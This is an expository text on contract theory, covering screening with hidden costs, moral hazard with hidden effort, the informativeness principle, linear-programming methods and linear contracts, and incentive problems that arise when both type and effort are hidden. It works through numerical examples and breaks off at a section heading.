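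The best menu offers the cheapest supplier 21 for 9 parts, the middle supplier 19 for 7, and the most expensive supplier 15 for 5. Their rents are 12, 5 and 0, and their virtual costs are 1, 3 and 5. The rents accumulate because the cheapest supplier could take the contract meant for the middle one, which already includes a rent to keep the middle supplier from taking the contract meant for the most expensive.

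Sometimes a cheaper type has a higher virtual cost than a more expensive one. Suppose the probabilities are 50, 10 and 40 per cent. The virtual cost of the middle type is then 2 + 0.5/0.1 = 7, and that of the most expensive type is 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. The formula would assign 3 parts to the middle type and 5.5 to the most expensive one, but no payments can make suppliers choose those quantities, since quantity can never rise with cost. The manufacturer does best by giving both types the same contract, 5 parts for a total payment of 15. Economists call this bunching and often rule it out by assuming a monotone hazard rate, which here means that the probability of all cheaper types combined, divided by the probability of the type itself, rises with cost.

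With a continuum of costs θ, let F(θ) be the probability of a cost below θ and f(θ) the density at θ. The virtual cost becomes

θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The rent of type θ is the area under the quantity schedule from θ up to the highest cost. Ordering one more unit from type θ therefore raises the rent of every lower-cost type, which is why F is in the numerator. Only suppliers at θ make the extra unit, so f is in the denominator.

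If the supplier's cost θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the virtual cost is 2θ − 1 and the best order is 11 − 2θ, compared with 10 − θ in the first best. As the cost rises from 1 to 2, the order falls from 9 to 7, and the gap below the first-best order grows steadily from 0 to 1. The expected profit is about 32.2, against 36.2 in the first best. These figures are close to those of the two-type example, and Laffont and Martimort say that a continuum of types adds little economic insight.

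### When types differ in more than one way

A supplier's type may include its cost for each of several parts, its fixed costs and its dislike of risk. Rochet and Stole (2003) observe that economists usually assume a single hidden characteristic, largely because this makes the problem solvable.

Even two unrelated costs interact. Suppose the supplier makes two different parts, each with a unit cost of 1 or 2, independently and with equal chances, and each worth the same to the manufacturer as before. Using the earlier menu separately for each part earns her 2 × 32.5 = 65. She can do better with a joint menu, built on a two-good model in Laffont and Martimort's book:

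- 9 of each part, for 32
- 9 of one part and 7.5 of the other, for 30.5
- 6.5 of each part, for 26

This earns 65.125. The gain is small, but it comes purely from tying together two purchases that have nothing to do with each other.

The problem is harder with a continuum of types. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, explain why the usual method fails when types differ in several characteristics. With one characteristic, the principal can write the rent as a function of the quantities and then choose the quantities. With several, types no longer form a line, so the rent can be added up along infinitely many routes, and no set of payments could produce most quantity schedules. Bunching also becomes normal, even when the distribution of types is very regular.

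Mark Armstrong showed that turning some agents away also becomes normal when agents have two hidden costs. Suppose the principal serves everyone, then lowers every payment by a small amount ε. The suppliers who drop out are those whose costs are both near the highest, and their share is proportional to ε². She saves ε on nearly everyone else. For small ε, this saving is larger than the loss from those who leave, so she never serves everyone. With one hidden cost, the share who leave is proportional to ε, and serving everyone can be best, as it is when the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2.

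Exact solutions are rare and easy to get wrong. Rochet and Choné worked out a solution for the case in which buyers' tastes for two qualities are spread evenly over a square. Twenty-five years later, McCann and Zhang (2023) showed in *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* that this solution had overlooked a group of bunched buyers. There had already been signs of this group in numerical simulations. Recent progress has come from narrowing the problem. Chen and Gui (2025) fully describe in *A Tale of Two Monopolies* the best selling scheme when buyers have two hidden characteristics with a symmetric distribution, under mild conditions.

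Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, allows products with any number of features but assumes that buyers can be ranked so that higher types value every product more. The seller can then sometimes discard most products and price the rest by the one-dimensional method. In one example, products vary in functionality and design, and the best menu gives every product full functionality and varies only the design. The same products are best under any prior, although their prices still depend on it.

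## Writing a contract when the agent's effort is hidden

Suppose an employer's project succeeds with probability 0.8 if her worker makes an effort and 0.4 if he doesn't. Success is worth 100 to the employer and failure is worth nothing. Effort costs the worker 10, and he gets zero if he refuses the job. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded, so the contract consists of two payments, b for success and f for failure.

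Effort raises the project's average value by 0.4 × 100 = 40 and costs 10, so the first best includes effort. An employer who could watch the worker would pay him 10 for working and keep 80 − 10 = 70. If she did not ask for effort, she would pay nothing and keep 40.

### The gap and the average

If the worker cares only about his average pay, a contract that gets him to sign and then to work must satisfy two constraints:

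- Participation: 0.8b + 0.2f − 10 ≥ 0
- Incentive: 0.8b + 0.2f − 10 ≥ 0.4b + 0.6f

The incentive constraint simplifies to 0.4(b − f) ≥ 10, or b − f ≥ 25. He therefore works only if the gap between the two payments is large enough, and signs only if their average is high enough. If success has probability p₁ with effort and p₀ without it, and effort costs c, the gap must be at least c/(p₁ − p₀), which is large when effort makes little difference to the chance of success.

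The employer first finds the cheapest contract that gets the agent to make the effort, then checks whether the effort is worth the cost. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart introduced this two-step method in 1983.

### A worker who can pay fines

If the worker can pay a fine, the employer can make both constraints hold with equality by setting b = 15 and f = −10. His average pay is then 12 − 2 = 10, which just covers the cost of his effort, and the employer keeps 70, as she would if she could watch him.

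Other contracts do equally well. She could sell him the project for 70 and let him keep whatever it earns. On average, he then breaks even if he works and loses 30 if he doesn't, so he strictly prefers to work. Laffont and Martimort call this selling the firm to the agent, and conclude that moral hazard is not a problem when the agent is indifferent to risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring such an agent.

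### A worker who cannot

Many workers could not pay a fine of 10, let alone buy the project for 70. If limited liability rules out pay below zero, the employer sets f = 0, and the incentive constraint then requires b = 25. Average pay rises to 20, so the worker keeps a rent of 10 and the employer's profit falls to 60.

The worker earns a rent because he can succeed by luck without effort. If the employer offers 25 for success, an idle worker collects 0.4 × 25 = 10 on average, so working hard must leave him with at least as much. In general, the rent is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). If the project could never succeed without effort, a bonus of 12.5 would be enough and the worker would earn no rent, even though he could not pay fines.

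In this example the employer's loss of 10 is the worker's gain, so no value is wasted. That changes if an idle worker succeeds with probability 0.6. The bonus must then be 50, which leaves the employer with 80 − 40 = 40. She would do better to pay nothing, let him idle and keep 60. The worker then makes no effort, even though effort would have added 20 in value at a cost of 10.

Unlike hidden costs, hidden effort does not earn the agent a rent by itself. The low-cost supplier already knew its cost when it signed, and it could turn down any contract that ignored this advantage. The worker knows nothing extra when he signs, so the employer can charge him in advance for whatever she expects to overpay him later. If he has 10 in savings, she can take it as an entry fee and then offer 25 for success and nothing for failure, which is equivalent to the contract with the fine. If he has only 4, she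 can take that, and his rent falls to 6. He therefore earns a rent only if something else, such as his lack of money, limits what she can take from him. The rent also disappears if he could earn 10 elsewhere, because the same contract then gives him only what he would have demanded anyway.

*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) credits the economists Sappington and Innes with the first work on limited liability in contracts between risk-neutral parties. They studied contracts that last a single period. In the 2026 paper, the contract runs to a fixed date, and the best one ties pay more closely to performance as that date approaches.

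### A worker who dislikes risk

Now suppose the worker gets utility √w from a payment w, so each extra unit of money matters less to him than the last. Effort lowers his utility by 1, and refusing the job gives him a utility of 2.

If the employer could see his effort, she would pay a fixed wage of 9, since √9 − 1 = 2. When she can't see it, a fixed wage gives him no reason to work, because he would get 3 by idling and only 2 by working. She has to make his pay depend on the result, which exposes him to luck.

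The problem is easier to solve in utilities than in payments. Let u₁ and u₀ be the utility he gets from his pay after success and failure. The constraints become

- Participation: 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₀ − 1 ≥ 2
- Incentive: 0.4(u₁ − u₀) ≥ 1

Both conditions must hold with equality in the cheapest contract. If the gap between u₁ and u₀ exceeded 2.5, the employer could narrow it and save money by exposing him to less risk. If he expected more than 2, she could lower both utilities by the same amount without affecting his effort. So u₁ = 3.5 and u₀ = 1, and she pays him 12.25 for success and 1 for failure. Average pay is 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.

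The employer pays 1 more than the fixed wage of 9, but the worker is no better off. The extra money only compensates him for the risk. She could remove the risk by insuring him against failure, but then he would stop working. For this utility function the extra cost equals the variance of his utility from pay,

p₁(1 − p₁)[c/(p₁ − p₀)]²

which is 0.16 × 6.25 = 1 here. It quadruples if effort becomes twice as unpleasant, and it grows as effort makes less difference to the odds. Laffont and Martimort derive an expression of the same form for another utility function.

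| Worker | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Average pay | Rent | Employer's profit | Profit if she saw his effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk, can pay fines | 15 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Indifferent to risk, cannot pay fines | 25 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Dislikes risk | 12.25 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 71 |

The extra pay a worker needs for bearing risk can also make the employer give up on effort that would be worthwhile if she could see it. An idle worker would accept a wage of 4, so effort adds 5 to the wage bill if she can see it and 6 if she can't. If success were worth only 14, effort would add 5.6 to revenue, so she would ask for it only if she could see it.

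### Paying for evidence of effort

When a project can end in more than two ways, the employer has to decide how much to pay for each result x. The best contract depends on the likelihood ratio l(x), which is the probability of x with effort divided by its probability without effort. In the worker example, it is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for success and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for failure. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the rule for an agent who dislikes risk and chooses between two levels of effort:

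1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − 1/l(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for result x, and u′ is the extra utility from a little more money. The participation constraint determines λ, and the incentive constraint determines μ. Since u′ falls as pay rises, the left-hand side rises with pay, so the agent earns more for results with a higher likelihood ratio.

In the example, λ = 6 and μ = 2, so the rule becomes √s = 3 + [1 − 1/l]. This gives √s = 3.5 for success and √s = 1 for failure, as before. Without the term in brackets, pay would be the fixed wage of 9.

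The best contract sometimes pays less for higher output. Laffont and Martimort give an example in which low, middling and high output are equally likely with effort, but have probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 without it. The same worker should then get 16 for low or high output and 1 for middling output, because both extremes are twice as likely with effort and so are equally good evidence of it. A worker who could destroy output would turn a middling result into a low one to collect the 16. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that higher output is always stronger evidence of effort.

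Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that when an agent is indifferent to risk, cannot pay fines and has two possible actions, the best contract pays only for the outcome x with the highest likelihood ratio l(x). Each unit of average pay that the employer attaches to an outcome adds 1 − 1/l(x) to the reward for effort, so paying only for that outcome gives the strongest incentive for a given average pay.

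*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) goes further and treats the contract as a statistical test, with one payment if the evidence favours effort and another if it doesn't. But as Holmström points out, the employer has nothing to infer. She knows the worker made the effort because the contract makes it his best choice. If the project fails, she pays him 1 instead of 12.25, even though she knows the cause was bad luck.

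She must be able to commit to the contract. Once the worker has made the effort, but before the result is known, both would gain by replacing the contract with a fixed wage of 9.5. He would avoid the risk, and she would save 0.5 on average. But a worker who expected this offer would not make the effort.

### Which signals belong in the contract

An employer can often observe something besides the result, such as a supervisor's report, the state of the market or the output of other workers. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström showed when she should use it. An additional signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result x already provides. This is the informativeness principle, and Steven Shavell published a closely related result in the same year. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y, given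 action a, has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action then affects only h, which does not contain y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the agent's action from y.

Suppose a supervisor looks in once during the project. A hard-working employee is at his bench half the time, because he also has to fetch materials, and an idle one is there a quarter of the time. For a given level of effort, whether the supervisor finds him there is unrelated to whether the project succeeds. The best contract for the worker who dislikes risk now has four payments, one for each combination of project outcome and whether he was at his bench.

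| Result | At his bench | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 12.25 | 10.03 |
| Failure | 7.11 | 0.44 |

Average pay falls from 10 to 9.67, so the visit removes a third of the cost of hidden effort. The worker is no worse off, because failure lowers his pay much less if the supervisor has seen him working.

Holmström proved that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it is free. The employer can let pay depend on it only slightly. The burden of risk from such a small gamble is almost zero, while the improvement in the worker's incentives is proportional to the size of the gamble. If the supervisor found an idle worker at his bench 40 per cent of the time instead of 25, the visit would still reduce average pay by about 0.07, but that saving is probably too small to justify sending anyone to look.

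A signal can also be useful because it reveals something about luck. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can tell which component failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was in a part he does not control.

The principle also helps explain the deductible in an insurance policy, the fixed amount of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer covers the rest. Suppose locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then some evidence that the customer left the door unlocked, but the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore have the customer pay the same fixed amount of the loss from any burglary and cover the rest.

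### Limits of the principle

The principle applies to agents who dislike risk. If the worker is indifferent to risk and can pay fines, the employer already gets the first best, and no signal can improve on it.

Limited liability creates another exception. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show that an informative signal can be worthless if it matters only where pay is already zero. For example, if the worker gets 25 for success and nothing for failure, the employer could inspect his tools after a failure, but a bad report could not reduce his pay. A good report would be worth rewarding only if failure with a good report were stronger evidence of effort than success is. For that, a good report would have to be more than six times as likely after effort as after idleness. Chaigneau and colleagues apply the argument to executives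 whose pay depends on luck. If a company has already dismissed its manager without pay after a catastrophe, finding out whether the manager was to blame does nothing to improve incentives.

When an agent has more than two possible actions, a signal may reveal one kind of misbehavior but not the kind that most tempts him. In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2019), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe a manager who can run a sound project, shirk, or spend the company's money on a hopeless project that interests him. His office hours reveal shirking, but they are useless if the hopeless project is the real temptation, since he would come to the office for that too. A signal that helps distinguish the desired action from every alternative is almost always valuable, though the economists found exceptions when several temptations are equally strong and the numbers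 balance exactly.

The principle does not determine how valuable a signal is, or which of two measures the principal should choose if she can have only one. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, derives conditions under which one measure is cheaper than another whatever the agent's costs and whichever action the principal wants. Many pairs of measures satisfy no such condition, so the better choice depends on the job. Xia also assumes that the agent's action does not change his attitude to risk. Frøystein Gjesdal showed in 1982 that without this assumption even a purely random element in pay can benefit both sides.

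It is also not always obvious whether a signal should raise or lower pay. *How should performance signals affect contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2022) studies contracts that pay a manager once output passes a threshold. Weak results across the industry should lower the threshold, but other good news about performance need not lower it.

The most serious difficulty in practice may be that workers do more than one thing. Holmström warns that judging employees against their colleagues discourages them from helping each other, even though the principle seems to recommend such comparisons because colleagues share much of the same luck. He also advises against removing the whole effect of oil prices from the pay of oil executives. Executives cannot control the price, but they decide how much to invest in response to it, and pay that ignored the price would distort those decisions.

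## Computing the best contract with many actions and outcomes

The worker in the last section could only work or idle, so one incentive constraint was enough. Most workers can also cut corners, spend their time on the wrong thing or work harder than the job is worth, and the contract needs a constraint for each of these alternatives. If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, a computer can usually find the best contract. But it is often a contract no employer would want to use, and much recent research is about how much an employer would lose by offering a simpler one.

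### One linear program per action

Suppose action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. The principal pays tⱼ when outcome j occurs. The agent is indifferent to risk and cannot pay fines, and one of his actions is to do nothing at no cost. The cheapest payments that induce action i solve this problem:

Minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ, subject to

- Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ, for every other action k
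- tⱼ ≥ 0, for every outcome j

This is a linear program because it only multiplies the payments by constants and adds them up. Standard software can solve very large linear programs. This one needs no separate participation constraint because payments are never negative, so an agent who signs and does nothing is no worse off than one who refuses. The principal solves one such program for each action, then chooses the action that leaves her the most.

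Grossman and Hart (*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, 1983) designed this two-step method to cover agents who dislike risk as well. The principal then solves for utilities instead of payments, as before. The constraints are still linear, but the cost of providing utility is now convex, so each problem is a convex program, which computers also handle well. The method replaced a shortcut that compared the intended action only with slightly more or slightly less effort. Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut can fail because the agent may prefer a very different action.

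### A worked example

Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, and with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average value | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 |

Hard work is the first best, since it creates 4 after costs and moderate work creates 3. Let a be the payment for the outcome worth 1, and b the payment for the outcome worth 7. The agent prefers hard work to moderate work if

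a/6 + 5b/6 − 2 ≥ a/2 + b/2 − 1

which simplifies to b − a ≥ 3. Average pay for hard work is a + (5/6)(b − a), so it must be at least 2.5. The principal can get it down to exactly 2.5 by paying 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. The agent then keeps 0.5 after his costs, so he would rather work than idle, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

Moderate work is cheaper to induce. A payment of 2 for the top outcome gives the agent 1 on average, which just covers his cost, and leaves the principal 4 − 1 = 3. If he idles, she earns nothing. The best contract therefore induces hard work and earns her 3.5.

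The old shortcut can fail after a small change to the numbers. If moderate work cost 1.9 instead of 1, a payment of only 0.3 for the top outcome would make the agent indifferent between moderate and hard work. But he would lose 1.75 at either effort level, so he would idle. He works hard only if the payment is at least 2.4.

### Actions that no contract can induce

For some actions, the linear program has no solution. We can add a fourth action to the example, steady work, which leads to the outcome worth 1 with probability 1/3 and the outcome worth 7 with probability 2/3. The agent could get the same probabilities by tossing a coin between moderate and hard work, at an average cost of 1.5. If steady work costs 1.6, no contract will make him choose it. Any contract pays the same on average for steady work as for the coin toss, so the coin toss leaves him 0.1 better off. Either moderate or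 hard work must be at least as good for him as the coin toss, so he prefers it to steady work.

Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, are the source of the general condition. A contract can induce action i if and only if no mixture of the other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower average cost. In symbols, there must be no weights γₖ, adding up to 1, with

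Σₖ γₖqₖⱼ = qᵢⱼ for every outcome j, and Σₖ γₖcₖ < cᵢ

If steady work cost 1.4, it would pass this test, and a payment of 2.4 for the top outcome would induce it.

The condition never rules out the first-best action. An agent who received everything the project earned would choose that action, although the principal would then have nothing left.

The method also requires a list of all the actions, which can be impractically long. An agent who can do any combination of 20 tasks has more than a million actions. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025) note in *One Action Too Many* that finding the exact best contract for one such agent is NP-hard when each task adds less value the more of the others he has done, so no known method is fast in every case. An efficient method exists for a narrower class of values, which economists call gross substitutes.

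### What goes wrong with the best contract

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with four actions and six outcomes in which the best contract looks absurd. The principal wants the agent to choose an action that costs the agent 2, but the agent could also choose a more strenuous one that costs 2.2.

| Value of the outcome | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
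|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the intended action | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance under the strenuous action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Best payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The agent gets nothing for the best outcome, 5.2, because only the strenuous action can produce it. The principal doesn't want that action, since it costs the agent an extra 0.2 but adds only 0.1 to the average value. As in the last section, this contract would reward the agent for destroying output.

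In the last section, a monotone likelihood ratio was enough to make pay rise with output. Better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort in this example too, but the agent can now work too hard as well as too little. Dean (2017) explains in *G5212*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, that pay is sure to rise with output if the agent is tempted only to work less than the principal wants. This is the case when the principal wants the hardest action available, or when effort has diminishing returns in a certain technical sense.

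With n actions, there is also always a best contract with at most n − 1 positive payments, because the program has only n − 1 incentive constraints. If an employer can distinguish a thousand levels of sales but the salesperson has only four actions, the employer never needs to pay for more than three of those levels.

Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, considered this dependence on the exact probabilities the theory's main problem. Outcomes matter only as evidence of the agent's action, and the same evidence could accompany quite different amounts of output, so almost any pay schedule is best for some set of probabilities. The theory does not explain why employers in very different businesses use similar, simple schemes.

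Their most extreme example comes from Mirrlees. Suppose output equals effort plus a normally distributed error, and the agent dislikes risk. The principal can then pay a flat wage and impose a severe punishment if output is extremely low. Output that low is overwhelming evidence of shirking, so the threat deters shirking even though an agent who works as agreed is almost never punished. The principal can always do slightly better by making the punishment harsher and rarer, so she can get as close as she likes to the first best, but no contract is optimal. A slightly wrong estimate of the error's distribution could ruin the scheme.

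### Small mistakes and how to insure against them

In the three-action example, a small error in estimating a probability can be costly. The best contract leaves the agent exactly indifferent between hard and moderate work. Suppose the principal thinks hard work produces the top outcome with probability 5/6 (about 0.833), but the true probability is 0.82. Hard work is then worth 3 × 0.82 − 2 = 0.46 to the agent, while moderate work is still worth 0.5, so he chooses moderate work. The principal's profit is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected.

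She can protect herself against this by giving the agent a small share of her profit in every outcome. If she gives him 5 per cent, the payments become 0.05 for the outcome worth 1 and 3.2 for the outcome worth 7. When her estimates are right, she earns 3.325 instead of 3.5. When the true probability is 0.82, the agent still works hard and she earns about 3.29.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this adjustment in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* to prove a general guarantee. They scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1, and assume the agent may choose any action that leaves him less than δ worse off than his best one. He might choose a slightly worse action because, for example, he misread the contract or the principal misjudged his costs.

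Let π be her profit from the original contract, and suppose she gives away a fraction s of it in every outcome. Any action that reduced π by more than δ/s would now cost the agent more than δ, so he will not choose it. She is therefore left with at least (1 − s)(π − δ/s). Setting s = √δ guarantees her at least

π − 2√δ + δ

If δ is 0.01, she loses at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that with enough actions, no contract does noticeably better in some cases. They also found an efficient way to compute the best contract of this cautious kind.

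### Paying a fixed share

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the outcome's value. It is the simplest contract that rewards results, and sales commissions are a common example. The worker in the last section who could not pay fines had a linear contract with a 25 per cent share, receiving 25 for a success worth 100 and nothing for a failure worth nothing.

In the three-action example, a share α is worth 4α − 1 to an agent who does moderate work and 6α − 2 to one who works hard. He idles until the share reaches 1/4, works moderately until it reaches 1/2, and then works hard. The principal should pay the lowest share that induces the action she wants, so she only has to compare two contracts. With a share of 1/4 she keeps (3/4) × 4 = 3, and with 1/2 she keeps (1/2) × 6 = 3. The best linear contract therefore earns 3, compared with 3.5 for the best contract of any kind. A half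 share creates the gap of 3 between the two payments by paying 0.5 and 3.5 instead of 0 and 3, so it costs her 0.5 more whichever outcome occurs.

In return, the principal can calculate the best share from each action's average value and cost, without knowing the probability of every outcome. Pay also never falls as results improve. Setting the share slightly too high is safer than setting it too low, because a slightly higher share never makes the agent choose a less valuable action. If she sets it at 0.51 instead of 0.5, she still keeps 2.94, but at 0.49 the agent switches to moderate work and she keeps only 2.04.

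Hart and Holmström give another argument for linear contracts, based on work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Agents often see how they are doing before the period ends. A salesperson who earns a bonus for 20 sales in a week may stop after reaching 20 on Wednesday, or give up after making only 5 by Friday. A commission pays the same for the next sale in either case. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent can see his progress, his output varies randomly over time, and his attitude to risk does not depend on his income. Under these assumptions, the best contract is exactly linear.

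Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that linear contracts also offer the best worst-case guarantee when the agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about. Dütting and colleagues proved a similar result in 2018 for a principal who knows only the average value and cost of each action. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also studies worst-case contracts for principals who only partly know the outcome probabilities.

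### How much a share can lose

In a 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues also show that with n actions, the best contract never earns more than n times as much as the best linear contract. As the agent's share rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves to ever more valuable actions. Each move adds no more value, after costs, than the principal would keep if she stopped at that share. The first-best value, which no contract can exceed, is therefore at most the sum of n such profits, so the largest of them is at least 1/n of it.

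The limit is tight, as a different three-action case suggests. Here each action leads to its own outcome with certainty.

| Value of the outcome | Cost to the agent | Value minus cost | Lowest share that induces it | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

The best contract pays 97.2 for the outcome worth 100 and nothing otherwise, which earns the principal 2.8. Paying the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value earns her at most 1. If the values grew a thousandfold at each step instead of tenfold, with costs to match, the best contract would earn almost exactly three times as much as the best share. Sharing does worse because a share large enough to cover the cost of the most valuable action gives the agent nearly all the value. Hidden effort causes none of this loss, since the outcome reveals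 what the agent did.

Other limits on the ratio depend on how widely the actions differ. If the highest average value is H times the lowest, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of H, however many actions there are, because actions whose values are within a factor of two of each other count roughly as one action in the proof. With values between 1 and 1,000, for example, the ratio cannot exceed 20. A similar limit depends on the spread of costs. The number of outcomes does not limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three outcomes.

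Linear contracts therefore do very badly only when there are many actions and both values and costs vary enormously. A more flexible pay schedule may not help, since even the best contract whose pay never falls with output can earn the principal as little as 1/(n − 1) of what the best contract overall would. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds better guarantees for linear contracts when the principal is also sufficiently uncertain about the agent's type.

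These guarantees cover the worst case, and a guarantee of one third of the possible profit would persuade few employers. In the first three-action example, the best share earned 86 per cent. The stronger reason to use linear contracts is probably that they require less knowledge and are harder to game.

### When the contract measures only part of the job

In all these examples, the outcome includes everything the principal cares about, so a share of it gives the agent a stake in the whole job. Often the principal can measure only part of what she cares about. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989, a teacher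 in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

Suppose a worker makes parts and maintains the machine that makes them. The employer can count the parts but cannot tell how well the worker maintains the machine. The worker is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides the time between the two tasks. If he spends m hours on maintenance and p hours on parts, the day's work is worth 10√(mp), so it is worth nothing if he spends no time on one of the tasks.

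If the employer pays a fixed wage, she can ask him to spend four hours making parts and four maintaining the machine. He has no reason to refuse, and the day's work is worth 40. If she adds a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of parts, he stops maintaining the machine, because every hour he moves to parts earns him 2 for no extra effort. If the burden of h extra hours is h²/2, he also stays two hours longer, because any more time would add more burden than bonus. He now spends ten hours a day making parts, and the day's work is worth nothing.

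Even a one-cent bonus would also end maintenance entirely. Counting the parts more accurately would not help, because this example has no measurement error and the worker does not mind risk. Paying the worker a share of the full 10√(mp) would solve the problem, because he would then divide his time equally, but the employer cannot measure that total.

Most tasks compete less fiercely than this. Let B₁ be the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the rate at which effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, in units where effort on a task makes further effort on that same task more burdensome at a rate of 1. With r for the agent's dislike of risk and σ² for the variance of the measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

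(B₁ − kB₂) / [1 + rσ²(1 − k²)]

Without measurement error, the bonus is simply B₁ − kB₂. If B₁ = 6 and B₂ = 10, it varies with k as follows.

| k | How the tasks interact | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Each makes the other easier | 9 |
| 0 | They do not affect each other | 6 |
| 0.3 | They compete a little | 3 |
| 0.6 | They compete strongly | 0 |

Above 0.6, the formula yields a penalty for measured output. But if the agent can reduce his measured output at no cost, he will do that to avoid the penalty, so the principal does best to offer no incentive.

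The formula assumes that the agent does some of both tasks, even though only one earns a bonus. This is plausible for a teacher who enjoys teaching pupils to think. If an agent would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would be useless. Weak incentives are therefore best for agents who will willingly do valuable but unmeasured work unless a bonus draws them to something else.

The principal can also change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when she has two workers, she should give one the tasks easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the workers are equally skilled. She can then offer strong incentives to the first without distracting the second. When performance is hard to measure, she can restrict what else the agent may do during working hours, which makes the intended work relatively more attractive.

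Fast-food chains provide some evidence for the theory. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the chain's name, paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest. The managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else, whereas a franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it. But franchisees may also differ from managers in their savings and their willingness to take risks, so unmeasured tasks may not be the whole reason for the difference in pay.

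## When type and effort are both hidden

Suppose an employer cannot tell veterans from novices in a hiring pool that contains equal numbers of each. A veteran, like the worker in the earlier examples, succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he idles, and working costs him 10. A novice succeeds with probability 0.5 if he works and never if he idles, and working costs him 7. Success is worth 100 to the employer, pay cannot fall below zero, and everyone is risk-neutral.

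If the principal could recognise the veterans, she would offer them 25 for success and the novices 14. Since she can't, a novice would ask for the 25. She might instead try to attract novices with a safer contract.

### Lying and then disobeying

Suppose she wants everyone to work and offers a menu of two contracts. The contract for veterans pays 25 for success and nothing for failure. The one for novices pays 21 for success and 6 for failure. Each worker's average gain, after the cost of any effort, is as follows.

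| The worker's choice | Veteran | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Own contract, works | 10 | 6.5 |
| Own contract, idles | 10 | 6 |
| Other contract, works | 8 | 5.5 |
| Other contract, idles | 12 | 0 |

A veteran gains nothing by only lying about his type or only idling, but he gains 2 by doing both, which is called a double deviation. The payment of 6 for failure is worth more to someone who expects to fail often, so his choice of contract depends on how hard he plans to work. The double deviation reduces the employer's profit from each veteran from 60 to 28.

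She could stop it by raising the veterans' bonus to 27.5, since a veteran would then get 12 from working. But a novice would get 6.75 from that contract and would prefer it to his own. She therefore has to check honesty and obedience together for all types.

### Myerson's general problem

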